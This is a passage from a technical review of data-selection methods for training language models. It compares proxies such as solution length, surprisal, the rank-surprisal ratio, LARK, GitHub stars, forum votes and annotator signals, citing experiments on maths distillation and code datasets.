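The studies in the last two sections used different datasets, students and tests, so their results for length and surprisal are hard to compare. In January 2026, Yang and colleagues, whose ranking of teacher models is described in the first section, tested both proxies on one set of maths solutions. They also tested the strength of the teacher, on the theory that a model that is better at maths writes better training data.

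### Eleven teachers and five students

They took 5,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and had eleven teacher models solve each one three times, giving 33 solutions per problem. The teachers are all reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and range from 4 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned five pretrained students, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each teacher's solutions, so the training sets differ only in their solutions. A student's score is its average accuracy on four maths benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem.

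The table shows the results for one student, Qwen-2.5-7B. Surprisal is the average per token under that student before training.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average length in tokens | Surprisal | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 9,070 | 0.82 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 10,474 | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 13,146 | 0.75 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 10,887 | 0.77 | 50.0 |
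| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 8,798 | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 10,993 | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 12,078 | 0.83 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 12,571 | 0.80 | 45.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 3,823 | 1.36 | 42.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 2,552 | 1.24 | 40.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 3,643 | 1.13 | 35.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than the 235-billion-parameter one from the same family. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, is better at maths than QwQ-32B, but its student scored 11 points lower.

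### The rank-surprisal ratio

Yang and colleagues argue that a good solution should be unlike what the student would have written, but not so unlike it that the student can't follow. Surprisal alone can't express this, so they also use the token's rank, which is 1 if the student gives it the highest probability of all possible tokens, 2 if it comes second, and so on. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a solution is

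$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k}$$

Lower scores are better. The next table gives three four-token passages. The first two are invented, and the third is the phrase "Check no extra trick" from a GPT-OSS-20B solution, scored by Qwen-2.5-7B.

| Passage | Ranks | Surprisals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely predictable | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 / 0.4 = 10 |
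| Plausible, but rarely the first choice | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 1.6, 2.2, 0.6, 2.6 | 10 / 7.0 = 1.4 |
| "Check no extra trick" | 153, 504, 18, 1,414 | 7.28, 9.62, 4.91, 10.69 | 318 / 32.5 = 9.8 |

The predictable passage scores badly because its surprisal, the denominator, is close to zero. The GPT-OSS phrase scores badly because its tokens are so far down the student's list. The middle passage does best, since its tokens are improbable but still near the top of the list. Across whole datasets, the ratio varies much less, from about 2.6 to 4.0. Computing it takes one pass of the student over the text.

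### Correlations with their signs restored

For each student, Yang and colleagues ranked the eleven datasets by a proxy and by the student's score after training, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are reversed. They averaged the correlations over the five students and dropped the sign. The signs below come from the full results in their appendix.

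| Proxy | Rank correlation with student's score |
|---|---|
| Teacher's size | 0.01 (direction varies by student) |
| Teacher's own score | +0.23 |
| Share of solutions with a verified correct answer | +0.33 |
| Surprisal | −0.49 |
| Rating by another language model | +0.52 |
| Length | +0.53 |
| Keyword score | +0.65 |
| Rank-surprisal ratio | −0.86 |

Longer solutions were associated with better students, and less predictable solutions with worse ones. The keyword score is a crude rule that combines length with how often a solution uses words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". It did better than a 32-billion-parameter model that read and graded the solutions.

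The results for length and surprisal depend heavily on three teachers. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 wrote solutions less than half as long as any other teacher's, with by far the highest surprisal, and they produced most of the worst students. When the correlations are recalculated from the published results without those three, the average for length falls to about −0.2 and the average for surprisal becomes slightly positive, so neither proxy is much use for choosing among the remaining eight. The rank-surprisal ratio still has a correlation of about −0.7 among those eight.

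Even so, the 0.86 is probably slightly too high. The correlation drops to 0.70 if ranks are capped at 50 instead of 100, or not capped at all, and the researchers compared these settings on the same eleven datasets. The ratio is meant to be specific to each student, but computing it with Qwen-3-14B for all five students still gave a correlation of 0.79, so much of what it measures may be common to them.

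### Choosing one solution out of 33

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used each proxy to pick one of the 33 solutions to each problem, then trained the students on the resulting 5,000 solutions. The random selection also has one solution per problem.

| Selection | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.9 | 53.9 | 45.7 | 22.1 | 70.2 |
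| Longest | 27.1 | 51.3 | 45.4 | 27.3 | 71.4 |
| Lowest surprisal | 28.9 | 53.3 | 46.4 | 23.5 | 73.4 |
| Highest keyword score | 31.2 | 58.0 | 51.6 | 25.8 | 72.3 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 34.8 | 61.4 | 53.2 | 28.5 | 78.6 |
| All from the best single teacher | 34.2 | 61.9 | 52.0 | 28.2 | 77.4 |
| 55,000 solutions, no selection | 35.3 | 58.9 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 72.7 |

Choosing the longest solution, which had worked well on Alpaca's chat data, gave worse results than random choice for three of the five students, though it improved LLaMA-3.1-8B by five points. The four Qwen students lost 4 to 9 points on MATH500, the benchmark on which they score highest, and most of the harm to them was there. A student trained only on the longest solutions may do more work than easy problems need.

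Choosing the solutions with the lowest surprisal, as GRAPE does, was only slightly better here than choosing at random for most students. The rank-surprisal ratio beat random choice by 6 to 9 points. Most of this gain seems to come from selecting solutions from good teachers. Between 45% and 77% of the selected solutions came from QwQ-32B, and training on the best single teacher's solutions did almost as well. When the researchers left out QwQ-32B and three other teachers, the ratio's lead over random choice for Qwen-2.5-7B shrank from 7.5 points to 2.7.

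Discarding wrong solutions before applying the ratio didn't help. The average over the five students was 50.7 with this filter and 51.3 without it. Training on 55,000 solutions, one from each teacher for every problem, raised the average to 52.5, but only because LLaMA-3.1-8B improved so much with more data. The two strongest students did better with the selected 5,000 solutions.

A builder who has to choose a teacher before paying for a full dataset can use the ratio on a small sample. With 200 solutions from each of six candidates, choosing the two with the best ratios for each student led to an average score of 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the best possible choices. Choosing the two largest teachers, which also wrote the longest solutions, gave 45.7.

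### LARK and learnability

*LARK* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) proposed another score and tested it on the solutions that Yang and colleagues had released. The score is meant to measure how fast training on a solution would lower the student's loss. A small training step lowers the loss by an amount proportional to the squared size of its gradient, so the relative rate of improvement is proportional to that squared size divided by the loss. Calculating a gradient for every candidate would take a lot of compute, so LARK estimates the rate from the student's predicted probabilities, which takes one pass through the text.

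Let $\ell_k$ be the average surprisal of solution $k$. Let $b_k$ be its average squared error, meaning the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a perfect prediction that gives the actual token probability 1. Apart from a constant factor, the score simplifies to

$$\text{score}_k = 2b_k - \bar\rho\,\ell_k, \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i \ell_i}$$

where the sums run over all candidate solutions to the problem. Higher is better.

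Suppose $\bar\rho$ is 0.5 and the student gives the actual token a probability of 0.2. The surprisal is 1.61 however the other 0.8 is distributed. If it all goes to one rival token, the squared error is $0.8^2 + 0.8^2 = 1.28$ and the token contributes 1.76 to the score. If it is spread evenly over thousands of tokens, the squared error is about 0.64 and the contribution is 0.48. A token the student predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing. LARK therefore favours solutions in which the student gives high probability to a single wrong token, on the theory that such an error gives training a clear correction to make.

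The table shows results with one solution per problem, averaged over three maths benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Local naturalness, a 2025 variant of the low-surprisal rule, measures how probable each sentence is given the problem and only the few sentences just before it. It then selects the solution whose sentences are most probable on average.

| Selection | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
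|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.7 | 10.8 | 23.4 |
| Random | 48.4 | 21.0 | 32.8 |
| Longest | 41.5 | 20.6 | 25.6 |
| Lowest surprisal | 46.4 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Local naturalness | 49.5 | 22.8 | 33.5 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 50.9 | 22.5 | 32.4 |
| LARK | 58.0 | 26.3 | 41.1 |

For all three students, training on the longest solutions or on the lowest-surprisal ones worked worse than training on random ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, training on the longest solutions was hardly better than no training. Choosing solutions by local naturalness worked slightly better than choosing at random, but scoring each solution took about four times as long as with LARK.

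Yu and colleagues also report that the training loss fell furthest on LARK's selection. This is weak support for their theory, because they measured the absolute drop, and the loss on less predictable solutions starts higher and so has further to fall.

### A conflict over the GPT-OSS teachers

The two studies, which differ in several ways, have conflicting results on which teachers suit Qwen-2.5-7B. In the first, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4 produced the three worst students. When Yu and colleagues trained on each teacher separately, those three were among the best teachers. Their students scored above 65% on the AMC, a school mathematics competition, while the students of Nemotron and Magistral scored below 55%.

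| | Yang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B | Pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B |
| Limit on answer length | 32,768 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Scoring | Average over 4 attempts | Correct if any of 5 attempts is correct |
| Tests used to rank teachers | Four maths benchmarks | AMC only |
| Passes through the data | 10 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
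| Penalty on repeated tokens | None reported | 1.1 |

The scoring rule could explain the conflict, since the student and the token limit are the same. A student that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50%, whether the score is averaged over attempts or one success in five attempts is enough. A student that solves every problem 30% of the time scores 30% under the first rule but $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, under the second. Training on terse, unfamiliar solutions may well produce an erratic student that does better under the second rule.

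The training and decoding settings may also favour short solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues found that a student needs many passes through long solutions before it reliably finishes its own, and Yu and colleagues made half as many passes at half the learning rate. The repetition penalty lowers the probability of any token that has already appeared, which probably disrupts a 10,000-token solution more than a 3,000-token one. Both differences would hurt students trained on long solutions, which would help explain why the longest solutions did so badly. Neither study isolates any of these causes, but scoring the same trained students under both rules would be an easy first step.

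Until someone does that, LARK's lead over the rank-surprisal ratio is hard to interpret. LARK gives high scores to the terse teachers' solutions, which would probably be a mistake under the first study's conditions. The GPQA results are a particular problem because a student could improve on this test just by finishing more often. Its questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, yet no model in the comparison scored above 68%. Many attempts must have repeated the same wrong letter or failed to give an answer in the required form. For Qwen-2.5-7B, GPQA accounts for more than half of the gap between the longest and the random solutions.

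### Filters on larger reasoning datasets

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. For each option they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks of maths, code and science. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although QwQ-32B itself scores lower on the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues also found QwQ-32B the better teacher for Qwen-2.5-7B, but the two teachers were nearly equal for Qwen-3-14B, and DeepSeek-R1 was slightly better for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

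Guha and colleagues also tried many ways of removing bad answers, such as having a language model verify them or keeping those that agreed with the majority. None improved the results significantly. Filtering the questions was more useful. The best filters used a language model's rating of a question's difficulty or the length of its response, and they did better than filters borrowed from pretraining. Length may be useful here because harder questions take longer to answer, so length can indicate a question's difficulty even if the longest of several answers to it isn't the best.

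The source of the questions mattered a great deal. When DeepSeek-R1 answered every question, the best maths source gave an average of 58.8 on the maths benchmarks, compared with 38.6 for the lowest-ranked source. Using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen, so here a wider range of sources did not make up for their lower quality. Sampling up to sixteen answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset.

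In *OpenMMReasoner*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that two data filters lowered benchmark scores. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, to reason about images, using about 583,000 solutions whose final answers had passed a check. Training on all of them gave an average score of 55.2 on three benchmarks. Removing extremely short solutions lowered this to 54.2. Filtering by difficulty, measured by how often the teacher had answered each question correctly, lowered it to 51.3.

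Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the loss of variety among the answers, but they didn't compare the filtered sets with random subsets of the same size. In their other results, the average fell from 55.2 with eight solutions per question to 52.9 with four, 52.7 with two and 50.5 with one, so the one-point loss from the length filter could just be the effect of having less data. The difficulty filter probably did worse than a random quarter of the solutions would have, so unless it removed most of the dataset, it took out something useful.

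Teacher strength mattered less than the number of solutions. Training on solutions from a 235-billion-parameter teacher gave an average score of 50.5 across the three benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for a 72-billion-parameter teacher. The smaller teacher's solutions gave the higher score on one of the three.

### What a strong teacher's solution can lack

A strong teacher can leave out steps that a weaker student needs. Suppose a problem leads to the equation $x^2 - 17x + 60 = 0$. A strong model may immediately write "so x = 5 or 12". A weaker model would have to search for two numbers that add up to 17 and multiply to 60, but the solution doesn't show that search. Training on it makes the student more likely to state the roots at once, whether or not it can find them. Yang and colleagues suggest something similar about GPT-OSS-20B, whose solutions move quickly and use unusual phrasing. Longer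 solutions are more likely to contain the missing steps. This would explain why length separates the terse teachers from the others but doesn't help rank the others.

A long solution can instead lack a clear path to the answer. Reasoning models try ideas, give up on some and start again, and a student trained on the whole text learns to write the failed attempts too, much as a cloned robot policy learns to miss a grasp before recovering. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for abandoned steps in 30,000 of DeepSeek-R1's maths solutions, and found them in 8,819. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B scored when the researchers treated those solutions in different ways. The general score comes from two benchmarks of science and other knowledge.

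| Treatment of solutions with abandoned steps | Maths | General |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| Keep them | 51.8 | 56.3 |
| Drop them | 50.9 | 56.4 |
| Replace them with solutions without such steps | 52.7 | 57.6 |
| Replace them with a smaller model's solutions | 51.5 | 70.5 |
| Rewrite them to suit the student | 54.2 | 71.1 |

Dropping the flawed solutions didn't help, but rewriting them raised the maths score and prevented the large loss on general questions. Luo and colleagues trained the rewriting model to remove abandoned steps and to produce text to which the student assigns high probability. They attribute the improvement to the fit between the rewritten solutions and the student.

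Solutions from a much weaker teacher preserved this student's general score almost as well. These replacement solutions, shown in the fifth row, came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fine-tuned model of the same size and family as the student. The same approach failed with Llama-3.2-3B. Solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its maths score from 31.5 to 25.4, while rewriting raised it to 33.9.

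## GitHub stars and forum votes as filters

Duration, length and surprisal are calculated from the demonstration itself, sometimes using a model. Material from the public web often also comes with ratings from other people. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, lets any user star a repository, which is a project's collection of files. Forums such as Stack Exchange and Reddit let readers vote posts up or down. These ratings are free for the builder to use and reflect human opinion, so they seem like a better guide to quality than a word count.

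### Five stars or more

Language models learn to write code by predicting files that programmers have published, so each file is in effect a demonstration. Some developers chose these files by popularity. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022), for example, trained its PolyCoder model on GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars.

In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether filtering by GitHub stars helps. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript files, with most near-duplicates already removed. They then trained the same model on the files left by each of four additional filters. They trained every model on 118 billion tokens.

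The star filter kept only files from repositories with at least five stars, which removed 69% of the data by volume. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. The other filters were based on the contents of the files. One kept files in which comments made up between 1% and 80% of the text, another removed near-duplicates more aggressively, and the last removed files with few characters per token, which often contain junk.

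The table shows the percentage of programming exercises that each model solved in at least one of 100 attempts. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python exercises, and the Java and JavaScript columns use translations of both.

| Filter | Data kept | HumanEval, Java | HumanEval, JavaScript | HumanEval, Python | MBPP, Java | MBPP, JavaScript | MBPP, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35 | 33 | 36 | 54 | 64 | 67 |
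| Five or more stars | 31% | 30 | 30 | 31 | 49 | 59 | 63 |
| Share of comments | 80% | 35 | 35 | 38 | 52 | 65 | 69 |
| Fewer near-duplicates | 80% | 38 | 37 | 37 | 55 | 66 | 71 |
| Characters per token | 95% | 35 | 35 | 36 | 53 | 65 | 68 |

The star filter lowered every score by three to five points. It also lowered the share of exercises the model solved on a single attempt. On a separate test of filling in a missing line, the filter lowered scores by ten points in Java, four in JavaScript and five in Python. Removing near-duplicates helped on all six sets of exercises, and filtering by comments helped on four. Ben Allal and colleagues combined those two filters for their final model, SantaCoder, and trained it for twice as long.

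Each row comes from a single training run, and a few points on HumanEval is only five to eight exercises. But the drop appears in every language and on all of these tests. *OpenCoder* (2024) also found a drop when comparing two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on all the code and the other on files from repositories with at least five stars.

### Less data or worse data

The simplest explanation is that the filter left too little data, although the resulting amount of repetition is usually fairly harmless. If a token is about three characters, the full dataset has about 89 billion tokens and the filtered one about 28 billion, so the unfiltered model went through its data 1.3 times and the star-filtered model 4.3 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new data.

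The timing also counts against repetition as the explanation. Ben Allal and colleagues report that the two models' HumanEval scores diverged early in training, and they conclude that the amount of data can't be the only cause. By the estimate above, the star-filtered model's training didn't repeat any data until it was almost a quarter complete. If the gap opened before then, repetition did not cause it. The experiment didn't include a model trained on a random 31% of the files, which would have settled the question.

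Strict filters seem to do more harm as training gets longer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which the company used a classifier to sort English web pages into twenty quality tiers, then trained models on only the best tiers. Keeping the top three tiers worked best at the smallest scale, and keeping the top six worked best at the largest. For its full-size model, Reflection kept nine. The tests used web pages rather than code, but the classifier was a much better measure of quality than a star count, so a star filter would probably do at least as much harm.

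If stars were unrelated to quality, the filter would have chosen files roughly at random, and a random third of the data should work as well as the full dataset until the model starts repeating it. A gap before that point therefore suggests that the files from popular repositories were worse training data for these tests.

### Variety and the choice of test

*OpenCoder* attributes the harm to a loss of variety. A plot of the files' internal representations showed that the star filter changed the distribution of the data considerably. The model trained on the filtered data also had a lower training loss, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better but less varied code. The lower loss is weak evidence of better code, because the two losses come from different datasets. Uniform code is easier to predict whether or not it is good, and repetition also lowers training loss.

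*Understanding the Factors that Impact the Popularity of GitHub Repositories* (2016) found that systems software, web libraries and frameworks, and documentation had the most stars. Students' solutions to programming exercises rarely attract any, but HumanEval and MBPP consist of such exercises, so the filter may have removed the files that most resembled the test. If so, its effect on professional programming would be smaller than the table suggests, or even reversed, but neither experiment tested this. *OpenCoder* does mention a good deal of well-structured code rich in algorithms, apparently among the files that the filter removed.

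The star-filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one at writing descriptions of Python functions, with 18.04 against 17.67 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the programmer's own description. Ben Allal and colleagues point out that the filter raised Python's share of the data from 28% to 32%, which may be the whole explanation. *Evaluating Maintainability Prejudices with a Large-Scale Study of Open-Source Projects* (2018) found no link between a project's popularity and how complete its comments were, which weakens another possible explanation, that popular projects have better documentation.

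### What a star measures

That study also compared popularity with code duplication, nesting depth, and the share of very large files and methods. It concluded that more maintainable projects were not more popular.

According to *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), developers star projects to show appreciation, to bookmark them, or because they use them, none of which requires reading the code. Projects tend to gain stars fastest just after their public release, and the number of stars has only a low correlation with the number of changes programmers have made.

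Users also star whole repositories, not individual files. Suppose a popular web framework has 20,000 stars and 3,000 files. A few hundred may be the carefully written core, while the others are tests, configuration and old examples. A filter that requires at least five stars would keep all 3,000 files but exclude a clean sorting function in a repository with two stars.

### Stars in later code datasets

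BigCode, the research collaboration behind SantaCoder, next tried conditioning the model on star counts. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) put a label at the start of a file giving its repository's star count in one of five bins: 0, 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and more than 1,000. Only a randomly chosen fifth of the files carried the label, so the model also learned to work without it. In principle, a user can then ask for code like that of a popular project. But every file in a repository gets the same label regardless of quality, so the model learns to associate the label with the project's popularity rather than with good code.

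*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a format that includes the repository name and file paths but no star label. The project instead used stars to choose among nearly identical files, preferring the copy from the repository with more stars and forks (a fork is a user's own copy of a project). Reflection AI uses the same rule for exact duplicates. This is a much safer use of popularity, because the model sees practically the same code whichever copy is kept. The surrounding projects can differ, but the more popular one is more likely to be the original.

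Some datasets for training models to fix bugs still use star thresholds. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) dropped Python projects with fewer than 1,000 stars or fewer than 1,000 pull requests, which left 229. The builders needed projects with many reported bugs and matching fixes, and popularity is a more reasonable proxy for activity than for quality. But the number of pull requests measures activity more directly, so the star threshold may add little. Reflection AI also excludes repositories with few stars from the software-engineering data it uses between pretraining and fine-tuning.

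The newer alternative is to judge each file separately. *Seed-Coder* (2025) had a language model rate a sample of code files from 0 to 10, then trained a smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict those ratings for all of its GitHub data. It removed roughly the worst 10% of files, which left about a trillion tokens in 89 programming languages. This takes more compute than filtering by stars, but it removes far less data and can separate good files from bad ones in the same repository.

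### Purchased stars

Anyone can buy stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories within short periods. It found six million suspicious stars, and 18,617 repositories that had apparently run a campaign to get them.

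Such campaigns surged in 2024. That July, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had one. About 90% of all repositories with campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by the time the researchers checked, compared with 5% of ordinary repositories. Judging by their names, most of the missing repositories offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, probably as bait for malware. Many of the repositories with campaigns that were still online concerned AI or blockchain.

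The smallest batch is enough to pass SantaCoder's threshold ten times over, and twenty of them would pass a threshold of 1,000. So a star filter can raise the share of malware in the data that remains. The damage is probably limited for now, since 84% of these repositories were active for less than ten days and an occasional snapshot of GitHub would miss most of them. The builders of StarCoder 2 scanned their files for malware and removed 59,442 out of 654 million. But their snapshot dates from September 2023, before the surge. (For the same reason, fake stars are unlikely to explain much of the SantaCoder result.)

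In a statistical model of repositories with fake-star campaigns, a 1% increase in real stars in one month was associated with 0.36% more real stars in the next. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with only 0.07% more real stars the next month, and the association turned slightly negative after two months. He and colleagues caution that they can't establish cause and effect from these records.

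### Votes in fine-tuning datasets

Forum votes avoid the problem of one rating covering thousands of files, because each vote applies to a single answer. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, supplied 400 of the 1,000 examples in LIMA, the dataset that lost to Alpaca's longest answers in GPT-4's comparisons. LIMA's creators started with the highest-scoring questions on each site and kept the top answer if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was at least 10. They also chose 150 examples by hand from highly voted posts in a Reddit community for short stories.

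LIMA also tested its Stack Exchange filter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 filtered examples got an average grade of 3.83 out of 6 from ChatGPT, compared with 3.33 for one trained on 2,000 unfiltered examples. This doesn't isolate the effect of votes, because the filter also removed answers of fewer than 1,200 or more than 4,096 characters, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. Since language-model judges tend to give detailed answers higher grades, the minimum length alone could account for much of the half-point gain. Comparing models trained on high-voted and low-voted answers of the same length to the same questions would show what the votes add.

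StarCoder 2's Stack Overflow data relies on other signals. Its builders kept questions with at least three answers, then had Llama-2-70B, a Meta chat model, rate 20,000 question-answer pairs. They trained a small classifier using the 10,000 highest-rated pairs as good examples, and made bad examples by attaching the other answers to the wrong questions. The classifier therefore mainly learned to detect answers that don't match their questions, which was the fault the builders had noticed in the data. The three-answer minimum still favours popular topics, because a question needs a fairly large audience to attract three replies.

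### How an answer collects votes

If $n$ people read an answer, a share $v$ of them vote, and a share $a$ of the votes are upvotes, its score is

$$\text{score} = n\,v\,(2a-1)$$

An answer's quality can affect $v$ and $a$, but $n$ depends mostly on how many people have the question, how long the answer has been online and where it appears on the page.

An early answer can get more votes than a later one that is equally good. Suppose 1,000 people visit a question, and 5% of those who read an answer vote for it. The first 300 visitors see only one answer. A second is then posted, and the site places it below the first because it ranks answers by score. If only a fifth of the remaining visitors scroll down to the second answer, it ends up with 7 votes and the first with 50.

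Votes also influence later voters directly. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor showed this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), a randomised experiment on a news site where readers rate each other's comments. Over five months, they gave some of about 101,000 new comments an upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. The first person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. Those comments finished with scores 25% higher on average and were about 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, the threshold LIMA used. Because the votes were assigned at random, none of this difference reflects the quality of the comments.

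The artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers compensated with upvotes. The upward herding was clear for politics, culture and business, but not for information technology, so it may affect votes on programming answers less, though those votes still depend on timing and position.

### A specialist answer and a popular one

Suppose 4,000 people read an answer about sorting a list in Python, and 400 of them vote, 280 up and 120 down. Only 40 people read an answer about a rare fault in a database driver, and ten of them vote, nine up and one down.

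| | Popular answer | Specialist answer |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 4,000 | 40 |
| Score | 160 | 8 |
| Share of votes that are upvotes | 70% | 90% |
| Upvotes per 100 readers | 7 | 22.5 |

A threshold of 10 votes keeps the popular answer and drops the specialist one, although people who read the specialist answer liked it better. Across a whole forum, the threshold mostly removes questions that few people ask. These may well be the questions a pretrained model answers worst, in which case their rarity makes them valuable in a way that votes don't measure.

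Using the logarithm of the score reduces the influence of audience size. Askell and colleagues did this for Stack Exchange data in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), rounding $\log_2(1 + \text{votes})$ to a whole number and adding a point if the asker had accepted the answer. In this example, the scores become 7 and 3, which narrows the gap but keeps the order.

Ranking by share of upvotes reverses the order, but ten votes are not much evidence. If every approval rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about an 89% chance that the specialist answer's true rate is above 70%. Some ranking systems allow for small samples by using the lower end of a confidence interval. The lower end of the standard 95% interval (Wilson's formula) is 65% for the popular answer and 60% for the specialist one, so the popular answer ranks first again. A builder could instead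 pull each rate towards the site's average. If the average is 75% and counts as ten extra votes, the specialist answer gets 82.5% and the popular one 70.1%.

The lower bound suits a builder who wants to avoid bad answers, and the adjusted average suits one who wants the best estimate of each answer's quality. The choice of small-sample correction can also decide whether rare subjects stay in the data.

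### Comparing answers to the same question

The two answers in the example also had different readers, and people who look up a driver fault may vote more or less generously than people learning to sort a list. Comparing answers only with others to the same question avoids this problem, since they share a subject and roughly the same audience. Keeping the highest-voted answer to every question also keeps every subject in the dataset.

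The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh and colleagues built from 18 Reddit communities to teach models which replies people prefer, uses timing as well as votes. It pairs comments on the same post and includes a pair only if the comment with the higher score was posted later. The later comment had less time to be seen, so readers probably did prefer it. If the earlier comment has the higher score, its head start could be the reason.

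These comparisons also have limits. They are impossible when a question has only one answer, and when all the answers are bad, they still pick one as the best. The condition on time discards every case in which the first answer really was the best. Correcting for views is also difficult because Stack Exchange publishes view counts for questions but not for individual answers.

### Insecure and outdated answers

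Votes can still be wrong when every answer has had a fair chance to be read and voted on. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) classified 785 Stack Overflow answers containing security-related code as secure and 644 as insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones.

The insecure answers also had about twice as many views on average (36,508 against 18,713), but their average score was nearly three times as high. Dividing average score by average views gives 0.38 votes per thousand views for the insecure answers and 0.27 for the secure ones, so a filter that adjusted for views would probably still have ranked the insecure code higher.

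This is likely because readers vote for code that solves their immediate problem. For example, if a program can't connect to a server because its security certificate is invalid, an answer that switches off the certificate check removes the error within a minute, with no immediate sign that an attacker can now impersonate the server. The secure answer takes longer and may not work the first time.

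Age causes a similar problem, because an answer keeps its old votes after the software changes. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (2019), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that only 20.5% of the answers readers had pointed out as obsolete had been updated. Stack Overflow can now sort answers by giving recent votes more weight, and a builder could similarly weight votes by date. That helps if someone has posted a newer answer and people have found it. It would not help with most of the obsolete answers in the study, because 58.4% of them were probably already out of date when they were posted.

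## Seniority, reputation and speed of annotators

A company that pays people to write or grade answers can choose them, unlike the readers who vote on a forum, and usually knows something about them in advance. Terms such as "senior annotator" tend to combine four signals that measure different things.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials (a degree, licence or job title) | Training in a subject | The task may fall outside that subject |
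| Years of experience | Practice, and the range of cases a person has seen | Knowledge goes out of date |
| Platform reputation (approval rate, number of tasks done) | Whether past clients accepted the work | Clients may approve careless work |
| Time per item | Whether the person can have read the material | Skill and carelessness both save time |

An annotator can rate well on one signal and poorly on another. A cardiologist with thirty years in practice who joined an annotation platform last week has strong credentials and long experience but no reputation there, and she may work slowly because the interface is new to her.

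### How many non-experts match one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested how many untrained people it takes to replace an expert. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how positive the news was. Ten workers rated each headline, and all 7,000 ratings cost $2. Six experts had rated the same headlines, so the researchers could calculate how closely a person's ratings followed the average of five experts.

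| Rating | One expert | One non-expert | Ten non-experts, averaged | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.444 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.418 | 0.689 | More than 10 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.340 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.201 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.530 | 0.844 | 5 |
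| Average | 0.603 | 0.433 | 0.694 | 4 |

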